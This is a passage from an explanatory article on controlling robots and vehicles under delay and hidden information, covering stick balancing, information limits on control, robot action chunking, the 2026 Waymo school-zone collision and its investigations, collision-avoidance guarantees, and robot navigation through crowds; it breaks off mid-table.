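By this measure, balancing a 1 m stick while watching its midpoint is worse than balancing a 25 cm stick while watching its top. Leong and Doyle invite readers to check this with an extendable pointer while wearing a cap that hides its upper part. They report that the model matches what people experience, but they give no measurements of their own. The remedy is to look higher up the stick or move the camera. A sharper picture of the midpoint would reduce the error but not the factor that multiplies it.

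### Measurements on people

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, measured how delay affected 27 beginners balancing a stick on a screen with a computer mouse. The stick always looked 23 cm tall, but the program made it fall like a stick of whatever length the researchers chose. They measured each person's reaction time by hiding the stick for half a second and timing the first correction after it reappeared. The average was 270 milliseconds. The mouse, screen and software added 122 milliseconds of delay, and the researchers added up to 300 more in steps of 50.

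At each delay, the researchers searched for the shortest stick that each person could keep within 20° of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. For 21 of the 27 people, this length was roughly proportional to the square of the delay, so doubling the delay made the shortest stick about four times as long. Leong and Doyle's formula gives the same pattern if people fail once the smallest possible amplification reaches a fixed level, because pT stays the same when the length l is proportional to the square of the delay T.

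Kovacs and colleagues compared the results with a simple controller that reacts only to the stick's delayed angle and how fast that angle changes. This controller can't balance a uniform stick shorter than ¾gT². The minimum length is 1.1 m with the average delay and 3.5 m when 300 milliseconds are added. At the minimum length, pT is √2, which corresponds to an amplification of at least 4.1.

All 27 people needed longer sticks than this. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in judging the stick's motion and in applying the intended force. In their model, a 10% error in the response to the angle more than doubles the shortest length. From the measured lengths, they estimate that people's errors averaged at most 14% if they all concerned the angle, or at most 40% if they all concerned its speed.

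The limit of ¾gT² doesn't apply to a controller that predicts the stick's present position from old readings. But people may not balance this way. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* fitted two models to data from 31 people balancing a real stick on a track. The model that reacted directly to delayed information fitted better than the one that compensated for the delay, whether people had practised for one day or many.

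### How little information is enough

Balancing a stick takes little information. Suppose someone knows only that a 1 m stick's lean, measured at the top, lies somewhere within a range 1 cm wide. After 0.2 seconds, the fall has stretched this range to 1.87 cm. A one-bit message, "left half" or "right half", then cuts it to 0.94 cm, slightly less than the original 1 cm. If the messages come every 0.25 seconds instead, the range grows to 2.19 cm before the first message cuts it to 1.09 cm, and the uncertainty keeps growing from one message to the next until the stick falls.

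In general, the range grows by a factor of e^(pΔ) between messages that are Δ seconds apart, and a message of R bits can divide it by at most 2^R. The controller therefore needs more than

p/ln 2 bits per second.

This is about 4.5 for the 1 m stick and 9 for the 25 cm stick. The number doubles if the stick can fall sideways as well as forwards.

Control engineers call this the data-rate theorem. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) traces its history. After early results for systems with one variable, Tatikonda and Mitter extended it to systems with several, in which only the growing motions count. Nair and Evans showed that the same minimum holds when disturbances and sensing errors can be arbitrarily large, if the aim is to keep the average squared deviation finite. A real stick is a nonlinear system, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information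 Constraints* (2019) reports that the theorem also applies to such systems near a balance point, with growth rates calculated for small deviations.

Even a cheap camera delivers far more data than the minimum. At 640 × 480 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 images a second, it produces 74 million bits per second, about 16 million times what the 1 m stick requires. Most of those bits are irrelevant to the stick, but a program that extracts the stick's angle 30 times a second, to a precision of one part in 256, still gets 240 useful bits per second. Delay therefore limits balance, rather than the data rate, and a camera with more pixels can increase the delay because its images take longer to process. The data-rate theorem gives only the minimum rate needed to keep the stick up, and keeping it almost still requires more information.

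### What one bit is worth

Touchette and Lloyd found a similar limit for any system that a controller tries to make more predictable. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they measure uncertainty by entropy, the average number of bits someone would need to identify the system's state. Without sensors, a controller can sometimes lower entropy by blind action. Friction, for example, brings a ball in a bowl to rest at the bottom wherever it starts. Their theorem says how much more a controller with sensors can achieve in one action:

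ΔH(with feedback) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C).

ΔH is the largest possible reduction in entropy, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has about the state X. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, states that each bit the controller gathers allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Take a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. The entropy is 1 bit, and blind flipping can't reduce it. Now suppose a sensor reports the position correctly 90% of the time, and the controller flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "on". The switch ends up off with a probability of 90%, so the remaining entropy is

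−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The controller has removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty, exactly the information in one sensor reading. No control rule can remove more with the same reading.

Uncertainty about how far the stick has fallen grows by p/ln 2 bits per second. A push made without information shifts the range of possibilities without narrowing it, so the controller's readings must supply at least p/ln 2 bits per second, the minimum in the data-rate theorem. Only information about the stick's state at the moment of action counts toward this minimum. A reading therefore loses some of its value if gusts and tremors disturb the stick before the controller acts on it.

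*Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to a wider class of objective functions. This matters because low entropy alone doesn't make a controller good; a stick lying on the floor is highly predictable but not balanced.

### Slow models on top of fast controllers

Many new robots run on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into motor commands. These models can handle a wide range of tasks, but they are slow. Designers therefore have the model produce a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, each time it runs, so that the robot doesn't have to wait for it before every movement.

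*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) describes a two-armed robot that carries out 50 actions per second. A model calculates these actions in chunks of 50. The robot normally performs 25 of them, pauses while the model calculates, then starts a new chunk. Calculating the next chunk while the robot is still moving removes the pauses, but the two chunks may not fit together. The old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

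Real-time chunking keeps unchanged the actions that the robot will perform while the model is calculating a new chunk of actions. The model fills in the rest of the chunk so that it continues smoothly from those actions, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph.

The total delay was about 109 milliseconds for a stationary robot and 139 milliseconds for one with a mobile base. The researchers also tested added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. In 480 trials, the robot performed six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable and making a bed. Each method's score was the share of the task completed per unit of time. Real-time chunking scored as well with the added delays as without them, but the ordinary method's score fell steadily as the delay grew. Under the added delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks made the arms shake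 so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop. In the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt, real-time chunking also completed clearly more of the steps than the ordinary method.

This is consistent with the limit for the stick, because the arms hold their position between commands. In most of these tasks nothing falls while the robot waits, so p is close to zero and delay mainly makes the task take longer. By the end of a chunk, the robot is acting on an image about 0.6 seconds old. In that time the lean of a 1 m stick would grow sevenfold.

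Shortening the calculation also helps. A follow-up by Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, trained the model in advance to continue from actions already under way. This cut the average delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, and the robot built boxes and made espresso about as successfully and quickly as before.

In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) use the fact that some information takes much less time to process than the rest. In GR00T N1.7, a model for controlling robots, processing the images and instructions takes about 60 milliseconds, and calculating a chunk of actions takes about 80 more. The robot's joint positions take almost no time to process. Park and Tulsiani let the images and instructions lag, but gave the part of the model that calculates actions new joint positions every time it ran. They also had each run finish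 only the next few actions instead of a whole chunk.

The robot could then correct its movements every 40 milliseconds. Its success rate improved on the strongest alternative by up to 23% in simulation and up to 30% on a real robot arm. The robot reacts faster only to what it can sense in its joints, such as an object slipping in its hand. If someone moves a cup that the robot hasn't touched, it still can't detect the change until the slow images show it.

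People have a similar division of labour, as Leong and Doyle show with a simple test. If you shake your hand in front of your face, it looks blurred, but it looks much sharper if you hold it still and shake your head equally fast. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but when the head moves, a reflex driven by the balance organs in the inner ear turns the eyes to compensate, with far less delay than vision.

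Designers of humanoid robots also put fast controllers underneath slow ones. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in the company's own robot:

| Layer | Task | Commands per second |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | understands scenes and language, chooses goals | not stated ("slowly") |
| System 1 | turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the joints | 200 |
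| System 0 | keeps balance and handles contact with the ground and objects | 1,000 |

System 0 is a fairly small network that uses only the positions of the joints and the motion of the body. Figure trained it in simulation to imitate more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The lean of a 1 m stick grows by only 0.3% in the thousandth of a second between System 0's commands. The actual delay is longer, because signals also need time to pass through the sensors, network and motors, but Figure doesn't publish the total. System 0 also can't detect a wet patch on the floor, so the slower layers have to detect it early enough to change the robot's path.

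### A robot that falls when it is switched off

Cutting the power is the usual last resort for an industrial robot. An arm can lock its brakes and stay in place, but a legged robot needs power to stay upright. A 1 m stick that leans by 1° when its controller stops hits the ground about 1.7 seconds later, with its top moving at 4.4 m/s. A robot whose knees give way would hit the ground sooner.

A legged robot's fallback therefore has to be an action, such as crouching or sitting down, which requires power and a working controller and sensors. A designer can give the balance layer its own battery and computer so that a fault in the large model doesn't make the robot fall. The robot may still fall if a motor or the balance layer fails, so people have to stay out of its reach. A walking robot also needs room to stop before it can crouch.

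Existing safety standards don't cover this problem. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industrial workplaces.

ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, the stage when national standards bodies submit comments, so manufacturers couldn't yet certify a robot against it.

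ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries aim to publish the standard around May 2028. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, gave these details in February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. DIN, the German standards institute, already plans to adopt the standard, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access, so it won't cover humanoids in people's homes.

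## A robotaxi and a child hidden behind a stopped car

Faster reactions help someone balance a stick because they can see it all the time, but even a very fast reaction can come too late when a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped vehicle. This happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school. The taxi's sensors could not see through the vehicles that hid her, but its software controlled how fast it drove past them.

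### The collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes in the United States and recommends ways to prevent them. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from a school surveillance camera and from the Waymo car.

At about 8.30 a.m. the car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, then turned left onto 24th Street with nobody inside. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front, and quickly crossed the road between that vehicle and the one ahead, a large Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 miles per hour (mph), braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need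 an ambulance.

The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. A car needs about 20 feet to speed up gently from 15 to 17 mph, and the robotaxi needed very roughly another 20 feet to react and brake. It could therefore have obeyed the lower limit and still reached 17 mph, but the NTSB does not say how fast it was going inside that zone.

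Only Waymo has said how much the car slowed down. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also reports that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's own peer-reviewed model. The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed and does not compare the car with a human driver.

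### Two federal investigations

The NTSB is still determining the probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened its own investigation on 28 January. According to its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA plans to examine whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. It will also look at whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits around schools and what the company did after the impact.

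NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children, and how often they drive through such zones. The public copy of Waymo's reply omits the answers. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in The Straits Times as *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the January investigation but gives no outcome.

The preliminary report neither blames nor clears Waymo, although some local coverage suggests otherwise. Newton's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says that the report "concludes" that the car did not behave recklessly, and that the NTSB found that heavy braking had greatly reduced its speed. The report contains neither finding. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* follows the report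 closely and adds that, according to preliminary police information, the girl crossed outside an available crosswalk and away from an on-duty crossing guard.

NHTSA wrote in January that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had the video, describes a queue of vehicles at a stop sign.

### How much slower would have been slow enough?

If Waymo's figures are right, a car going only about 1 mph slower would have stopped in time. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a slows from speed v to speed u over a distance

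d = (v² − u²)/(2a).

A car that starts at speed w and just manages to stop in the same distance satisfies w²/(2a) = d. The braking rate cancels out, which leaves

w = √(v² − u²) = √(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph.

This calculation leaves out the delay between the girl's appearance and the start of braking. Including the delay raises the answer slightly, because a slower car also travels less far during it. The table shows the results for three braking rates, from moderately hard to about the limit of tyre grip on a dry road.

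| Braking rate | Distance braked before impact | Extra distance needed to stop | Highest safe starting speed, no delay | Highest safe starting speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 5.1 m | 0.7 m | 15.9 mph | 16.2 mph |
| 7 m/s² | 3.6 m | 0.5 m | 15.9 mph | 16.3 mph |
| 9 m/s² | 2.8 m | 0.4 m | 15.9 mph | 16.3 mph |

The rounding in Waymo's figures matters more than the braking rate. If the car was doing 16.5 mph at the start, the no-delay answer falls to 15.4 mph. At the middle braking rate, the car would have stopped with about 40 cm to spare from 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left.

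The car could also have stopped in time by starting to brake 0.07 seconds sooner, because at 17 mph it covers half a metre in that time. Waymo has not published the car's actual reaction time.

These calculations assume that the slower car is in the same place when the girl appears, but a car that had driven more slowly since the corner would have been further back. The girl had also almost crossed in front of the car, since she came from its left and its right side hit her. A car that arrived a few tenths of a second later might have missed her without stopping, unless she saw it and froze.

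Waymo's comparison with a human driver depends on reaction time. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², a human who hits the girl at 14 mph instead of 6 mph started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But if the car's own delay was 0.25 seconds, a human who reacted 0.3 seconds later could still have stopped in time by driving more slowly, at about 13 mph.

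Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, criticises Waymo's comparison in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* because the company's model starts when the danger becomes visible. It measures how well a driver reacts, but not whether the driver should already have slowed down. He considers a child running out between cars at school drop-off an ordinary event that a careful driver expects. He also notes in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

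Koopman's objection shows that Waymo, with its 14 mph figure, answers a narrower question than the one NHTSA is investigating. It doesn't show that most human drivers would have done better, because nobody has published how fast people drive past that queue in the morning. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

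### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists have a name for the situation of a car that can no longer stop in time. Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama introduced the term "inevitable collision state" in the early 2000s for a state from which a robot will eventually collide whatever it does. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to aircraft. An aircraft that has entered a valley too narrow to turn in and too steep to climb out of is in such a state well before it reaches the rock. The paper defines the set of these states as

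X_ICS = {x | for every path η in Γ(x, ∞) there is an s ≥ 0 with η(s) in X⁻}.

Γ(x, ∞) is the set of all endless paths that the vehicle can physically follow from state x. For a path η in this set, η(s) is the point reached after a distance s. X⁻ is the set of forbidden states, such as those inside a mountain. If at least one path avoids X⁻ forever, x is not an inevitable collision state.

For a car that can only brake in a straight line towards a fixed obstacle, the definition reduces to a stopping distance. With a delay τ, a collision is inevitable once the obstacle is closer than

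vτ + v²/(2a).

If τ is 0.25 seconds and a is 7 m/s², this distance is 2.5 m at 10 mph, 4.9 m at 15 mph, 6.0 m at 17 mph and 11.7 m at 25 mph. By Waymo's figures, the car was about half a metre too close to stop in time when the girl came into view. The car might still have avoided her by swerving, which this formula leaves out.

The definition of an inevitable collision state covers all future time, so to stay out of such states a robot has to know where every obstacle is and how it will move from now on. A robot with a limited view can't know this. Any corner could hide a lorry that will hit the robot whether it drives on, reverses or stays where it is. If the robot has to allow for that lorry, every state it can be in might be an inevitable collision state, and the concept no longer helps it choose what to do.

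This is why nobody can guarantee that a robot with a limited view will never be in a collision. Even a perfect view would not be enough on a public road, because other drivers can run into a parked car. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) adopts this conclusion from earlier work and adds that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a crash would be neither possible nor meaningful.

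### Passive safety

A robot can still satisfy a weaker guarantee, called passive safety, that it will be at rest if a collision happens. Fraichard, Sara Bouraine and Hassen Salhi worked this out for robots that see only part of their surroundings. The robot enters only states from which it can stop before anything hidden could reach it. In *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023), the guarantee for robots among pedestrians is likewise a full stop before any possible collision.

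Keeping this promise beside a row of stopped vehicles can require very low speeds. Let s be the sideways distance from the vehicles to the path of the passing car, and w the speed of a child who runs out. The child reaches the car's path after a time s/w. The car needs a time τ + v/a to stop, so its speed must satisfy

v ≤ a(s/w − τ).

With the same delay and braking rate as before, the highest speeds are:

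| Distance from the vehicles to the car's path | Child walking at 1.5 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 6.5 mph | 1.3 mph |
| 1.5 m | 11.7 mph | 3.9 mph |
| 2 m | 17.0 mph | 6.5 mph |

Driving past a 100 m queue takes 13 seconds at 17 mph, 34 seconds at 6.5 mph and almost three minutes at 1.3 mph. These times assume that a child could appear from any point along the queue. If the car could see that most of the gaps were empty, it could drive faster past those gaps.

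Passive safety also depends on what the robot can sense. A robot with no rear sensors can't detect when it should stop for something approaching from behind. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) defines a variant, passive orientation safety, in which each robot is responsible only for a sector around the direction it faces. If everything that moves covers its own 180°, no collisions occur. The proof relies on the others covering their sectors, which a designer can arrange in a warehouse full of robots but not on a street with children.

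A stationary robot can still be dangerous. A child who runs into a stopped car will usually be less badly hurt than one hit by a moving car, but a car that stops on a railway crossing endangers its passengers.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed another kind of promise in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Under their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a self-driving car may be in a collision but should never cause one. The rules state how much room the car must leave and how it must respond when it has too little.

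The best-known rule covers following another car. The rear car must be able to stop without hitting the front one even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car is still speeding up when this happens. The smallest safe distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½Aρ² + (vᵣ + Aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, A is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the braking rate it promises to reach, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

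For two cars at 10 m/s (22 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, A = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the required distance is 5 + 0.25 + 15.1 − 6.25 = 14.1 m. If the rear car may assume that the front car brakes no harder than 4 m/s², the distance falls by almost half, to 7.9 m, with no change to the rear car's sensors or brakes.

RSS needs a further assumption for hidden road users, and one of the examples in the original paper is a child behind a parked car. The most cautious rule would treat every hidden place as occupied by something moving at the worst possible speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this rule because it leads to over-defensive driving. A car pulling out past a building could never move, because a car far down the hidden road might always be travelling fast enough to hit it. They instead limit the speed that a driver must expect from a hidden car. The car pulling out must approach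 slowly enough to be safe if hidden traffic obeys that limit, and any higher speed by the hidden car counts as unreasonable under RSS.

Under one RSS condition for hidden pedestrians, the car must stop accelerating from the moment the pedestrian can first be seen. According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), RSS may therefore require a speed below 10 km/h (6 mph) near places that block the view, even before anyone appears. The Waymo car passed the queue at almost three times that speed. This doesn't show that it broke a rule, since RSS is not law in California.

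The same paper points out that RSS was designed mainly to ensure that the car is not responsible for a crash, which does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a child runs faster than the rules assume, a car can follow every rule and still hit her.

### Who chooses the assumptions

How strict RSS is depends on the values people assume for how hard other cars may brake and how fast hidden children may run. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a formal logic of obligations and permissions, observes that RSS separates acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving. It calls this distinction social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can use physics to calculate a car's stopping distance, but not to determine how much delay people will tolerate to protect a child who is probably not there.

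IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, addresses part of this problem. It sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to make in common traffic situations, such as how quickly they may accelerate or change direction. It does not fix the values, so two companies can follow the standard and their cars can still pass the same queue at different speeds. A regulator that wanted the cars to drive alike would have to set the values itself.

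A planner that assumes the worst requires only limits on what others can do, not probabilities. Its guarantee holds whatever others do within those limits. But it makes the car drive more slowly on every street, including those where a hidden child is extremely unlikely.

A planner that accounts for how likely hazards are can drive faster on quiet streets and more slowly outside schools. Suppose it treats hitting a child as equivalent to 1,000 hours of delay, an arbitrary figure. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph along a 100 m queue adds about 9 seconds. Since 1,000 hours is 3.6 million seconds, slowing down is worthwhile if it would prevent the collision and the chance that a child runs out exceeds about one in 390,000.

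The answer then depends on estimating that chance correctly. Suppose a child runs out on one in a million drives past a queue this long, averaged over all streets and times of day, but on one in 10,000 at school drop-off. A planner that uses the average will keep going at 17 mph at drop-off, when it should slow down by much more than 7 mph. The Waymo car had plenty of evidence that it was driving at school drop-off, because it had just left a passenger at the school. Waymo hasn't explained how the software chose 17 mph, so we don't know whether it used that evidence.

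It is hard to estimate how likely such rare events are, even with a large fleet, and a planner that underestimates the chance will drive too fast without any sign that something is wrong. The choice of 1,000 hours matters just as much, because with 10,000 hours the planner would slow down for a chance ten times smaller.

Designers can combine the two approaches by using worst-case limits that depend on the situation. Outside a school at 8.30 a.m., the limits would allow for a child running out from any gap. They would not allow for this on a motorway with no footpath, so the guarantee would not cover a child who ran out there.

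### Moving to see more

The car could have reduced its uncertainty about the girl only by using information from beyond its own sensors or by changing course. The school's surveillance camera was recording the street, and a car that received the video might have detected her sooner. A car can also improve its view by changing position.

Suppose the girl is standing between two stopped vehicles, half a metre back from the line of their sides and one metre beyond the corner of the nearer one. A sensor at the front of an approaching car is two metres to the side of that line. It can first detect her when it is 1 × (1 + 2/0.5) = 5 m away along the road. At 17 mph the car needs 6.0 m to stop. If the car drives one metre farther from the stopped vehicles, the sensor can detect her at 1 × (1 + 3/0.5) = 7 m, early enough to stop. She also has farther to run before she reaches the car's path. A car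 can't always move over, because the street may be too narrow or have parked cars on the other side.

At a junction where a building blocks the view, waiting doesn't help, so the driver has to edge forward until the sensors can detect cars round the corner. Suppose again that a collision is as bad as losing 1,000 hours, and that edging forward takes 3 seconds and reveals an approaching car 95% of the time. Edging forward is then better than pulling out blind if the chance of an approaching car is more than about one in 1.1 million, so it is worth doing at almost any junction. The car must still be able to stop before its front enters the other lane, because otherwise edging forward could itself cause a collision.

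A planner can also allow for what it will see later. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes one that tracks where hidden road users could be. If the car saw an empty gap one second ago, and pedestrians run at no more than 3 m/s, anyone in the gap now must be within 3 m of an area the car could not see then. The planner then builds a tree of plans, with a branch for each thing the car might observe next, including nothing.

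This lets the car drive faster without giving up its guarantee. If the view of a crossing opens up 10 m before the car reaches it, a car at 17 mph can keep its speed until then and brake only if someone is there. A planner that didn't account for future observations would have to slow the car earlier in case someone was there. Nyberg and colleagues report that accounting for them made their method less cautious while still guaranteeing that the car avoided collisions. They demonstrated it in one difficult simulated scene, and any guarantee of this kind holds only if hidden road users stay within the assumed limits.

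Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac had earlier treated the problem as a game between the car and a hidden road user who tries to hit it. Their solution gives the starting positions and speeds from which the car can always avoid a collision, even if it detects the other road user only along the way.

Memory helps with hidden people whom the car has already seen. *BeyondSight* (Papais et al., 2026) compares its planner with SparseDrive, an existing planner, in a scene where another vehicle completely hid a road user. SparseDrive stopped tracking the road user as soon as the sensors lost sight of it, and planned a route that crossed the road user's actual future path. BeyondSight's planner continued to assume that the road user was there and left more room. Papais et al. also collected 600 cases in which hidden road users would come within 12 m of the car's planned path over the next four seconds, and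 their results suggest that memory helps most there.

Such a memory would have helped in Santa Monica only if the robotaxi had seen the girl before she disappeared behind the vehicles, but she got out on the side facing away from the robotaxi. Planning for future observations would also have helped little at 17 mph if the robotaxi first saw her from 5 m away. It would have had to slow down before it saw her, based on its location and the time of day.

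## A robot crossing a crowd that reacts to it

People in a crowd usually see a robot coming and make room for it, so where they walk depends partly on where the robot goes. A planner that doesn't account for this may find no way through a crowd that people cross easily.

### The freezing robot problem

Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a long detour. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

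Uncertainty about where people will go is often part of the problem. Suppose each person takes up a circle 0.5 m wide, and the planner's estimate of their velocity may be off by up to 0.5 m/s in any direction. After t seconds, the person could be anywhere in a circle 0.5 + t metres wide. The table compares this circle with the gaps in two evenly spaced crowds. At 0.4 people per square metre, each person has 2.5 m² of floor, or a square 1.6 m wide. This leaves 1.1 m between neighbours.

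| Seconds ahead | Width of the region one person may occupy | Gap left at 0.1 people/m² | Gap left at 0.4 people/m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m | 2.7 m | 1.1 m |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.7 m | 0.1 m |
| 3 | 3.5 m | none | none |
| 5 | 5.5 m | none | none |

People in a real crowd don't stand on a grid. If they stand at random, with 0.4 people per square metre, about 2% of the floor lies outside every circle three seconds ahead, and less than 0.01% does five seconds ahead. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s covers only 1.5 m in five seconds, so it can't plan a safe route across the room.

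Some engineers deliberately keep these circles small because a robot can replan many times a second. They expect new observations to arrive before the robot has to rely on a distant forecast, so they hold the uncertainty of every forecast at the level of the sensors' error. Trautman explains in his Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), that this works only if the crowd is sparse enough.

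### Why better forecasts of each person don't solve it

Trautman argues that a robot can freeze even if its planner knows exactly where everyone will walk. He scores each possible path by its length plus a penalty for any collisions, so lower is better. Adding a person can only add penalties, so the best path's score rises as people fill a room of fixed size. Uncertainty spreads the risk of collision over more of the floor, so it can't lower that score.

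For example, suppose three friends, each 0.5 m wide, walk side by side down a corridor 2.5 m wide, with gaps of 25 cm between them and on either side. A robot 0.5 m wide coming the other way can't fit through any of the gaps. A planner with a perfect forecast of the friends' present course would turn the robot round. But if one of the outer friends moves 25 cm to the nearest wall and the middle friend moves 20 cm the other way, the gap between them widens to 70 cm and the robot can pass.

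The forecast in this argument is perfect only if people ignore the robot. To forecast people who make room for the robot, a planner needs to know how they would respond to each path it might take. More data about each person's individual path can't provide that knowledge.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

A planner could assume that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot chooses. Trautman rejects this because it assumes that the robot can fully control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous. He instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. His method, called interacting Gaussian processes, has four steps:

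1. Predict each person's path separately, using a Gaussian process, which here is a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. The planner learns from recorded walks that people mostly go straight and sometimes curve slightly, then fits the distribution to the person's positions so far. It does the same for the robot, using the robot's known destination.
2. Make combinations of paths less probable if they bring two bodies close together. For each pair and each moment, multiply the probability by 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between the two. The number h sets the size of the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets its strength.
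3. Draw many combinations at random from the separate predictions, with one path for the robot and one for each person, and weight each combination by the factors from step 2.
4. Find the most probable combination and have the robot take the first step of its path. Then start again with new observations, about ten times a second.

With f for a path, z for the observations and ψ for the product of all the factors in step 2, the joint prediction is

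p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) ∝ ψ × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f₁ | z₁) × … × p(fₙ | zₙ).

Suppose a robot and a person are heading straight for each other in a corridor. Considered separately, each has a 60% chance of going straight on and a 20% chance of swerving to each side. To simplify the calculation, we count only the moment when they pass and set α to 0.99. They pass at a distance h if only one swerves, and 2h if they swerve to opposite sides of the corridor.

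| Outcome | Probability from separate predictions | Factor | Probability from joint prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go straight on | 36% | 0.01 | 1.4% |
| One swerves (four ways) | 48% | 0.40 | 72% |
| Both swerve, to opposite sides of the corridor (two ways) | 8% | 0.87 | 26% |
| Both swerve, to the same side (two ways) | 8% | 0.01 | 0.3% |

A planner that predicts the person's path separately from the robot's would expect the person to go straight on, so the robot would always have to swerve. If people on both sides left no room, the robot would freeze. In the joint prediction, the person swerves in two of the four most probable outcomes, and the robot swerves in the other two.

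The planner can also respond to a person who doesn't cooperate. If the person keeps coming and the chance that they will go straight on rises to 98%, the robot becomes 33 times as likely to swerve to its right as the person is to swerve to theirs.

### Trials in a cafeteria

Trautman tested the method at lunchtime in a Caltech dining hall. A wheeled robot with a sun hat and a tablet for a face had to travel 6 m between the food counters at no more than 0.3 m/s. Three overhead stereo cameras tracked the diners. The diners had no instructions, although signs at the entrances warned them about the robot. To replan fast enough, the planners accounted for only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

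Trautman recorded 488 runs over about three months. In 85 of them, people steered the robot by remote control. In another 80, a reactive planner drove the robot straight ahead and controlled only its speed. The remaining 323 runs compared a non-cooperative planner, which predicted each person separately, with two versions of the joint method. Of these three planners, only the simpler version of the joint method did not estimate which food counter each person was heading for.

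Trautman followed the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of a person or wall and neither side seemed to be avoiding a collision. He counted the runs he stopped as unsafe. The densest crowds had more than about 0.8 people per square metre, and at one person per square metre people stood shoulder to shoulder.

| Crowd | Non-cooperative: unsafe runs | Joint, simpler: unsafe runs | Joint, fuller: unsafe runs |
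|---|---|---|---|
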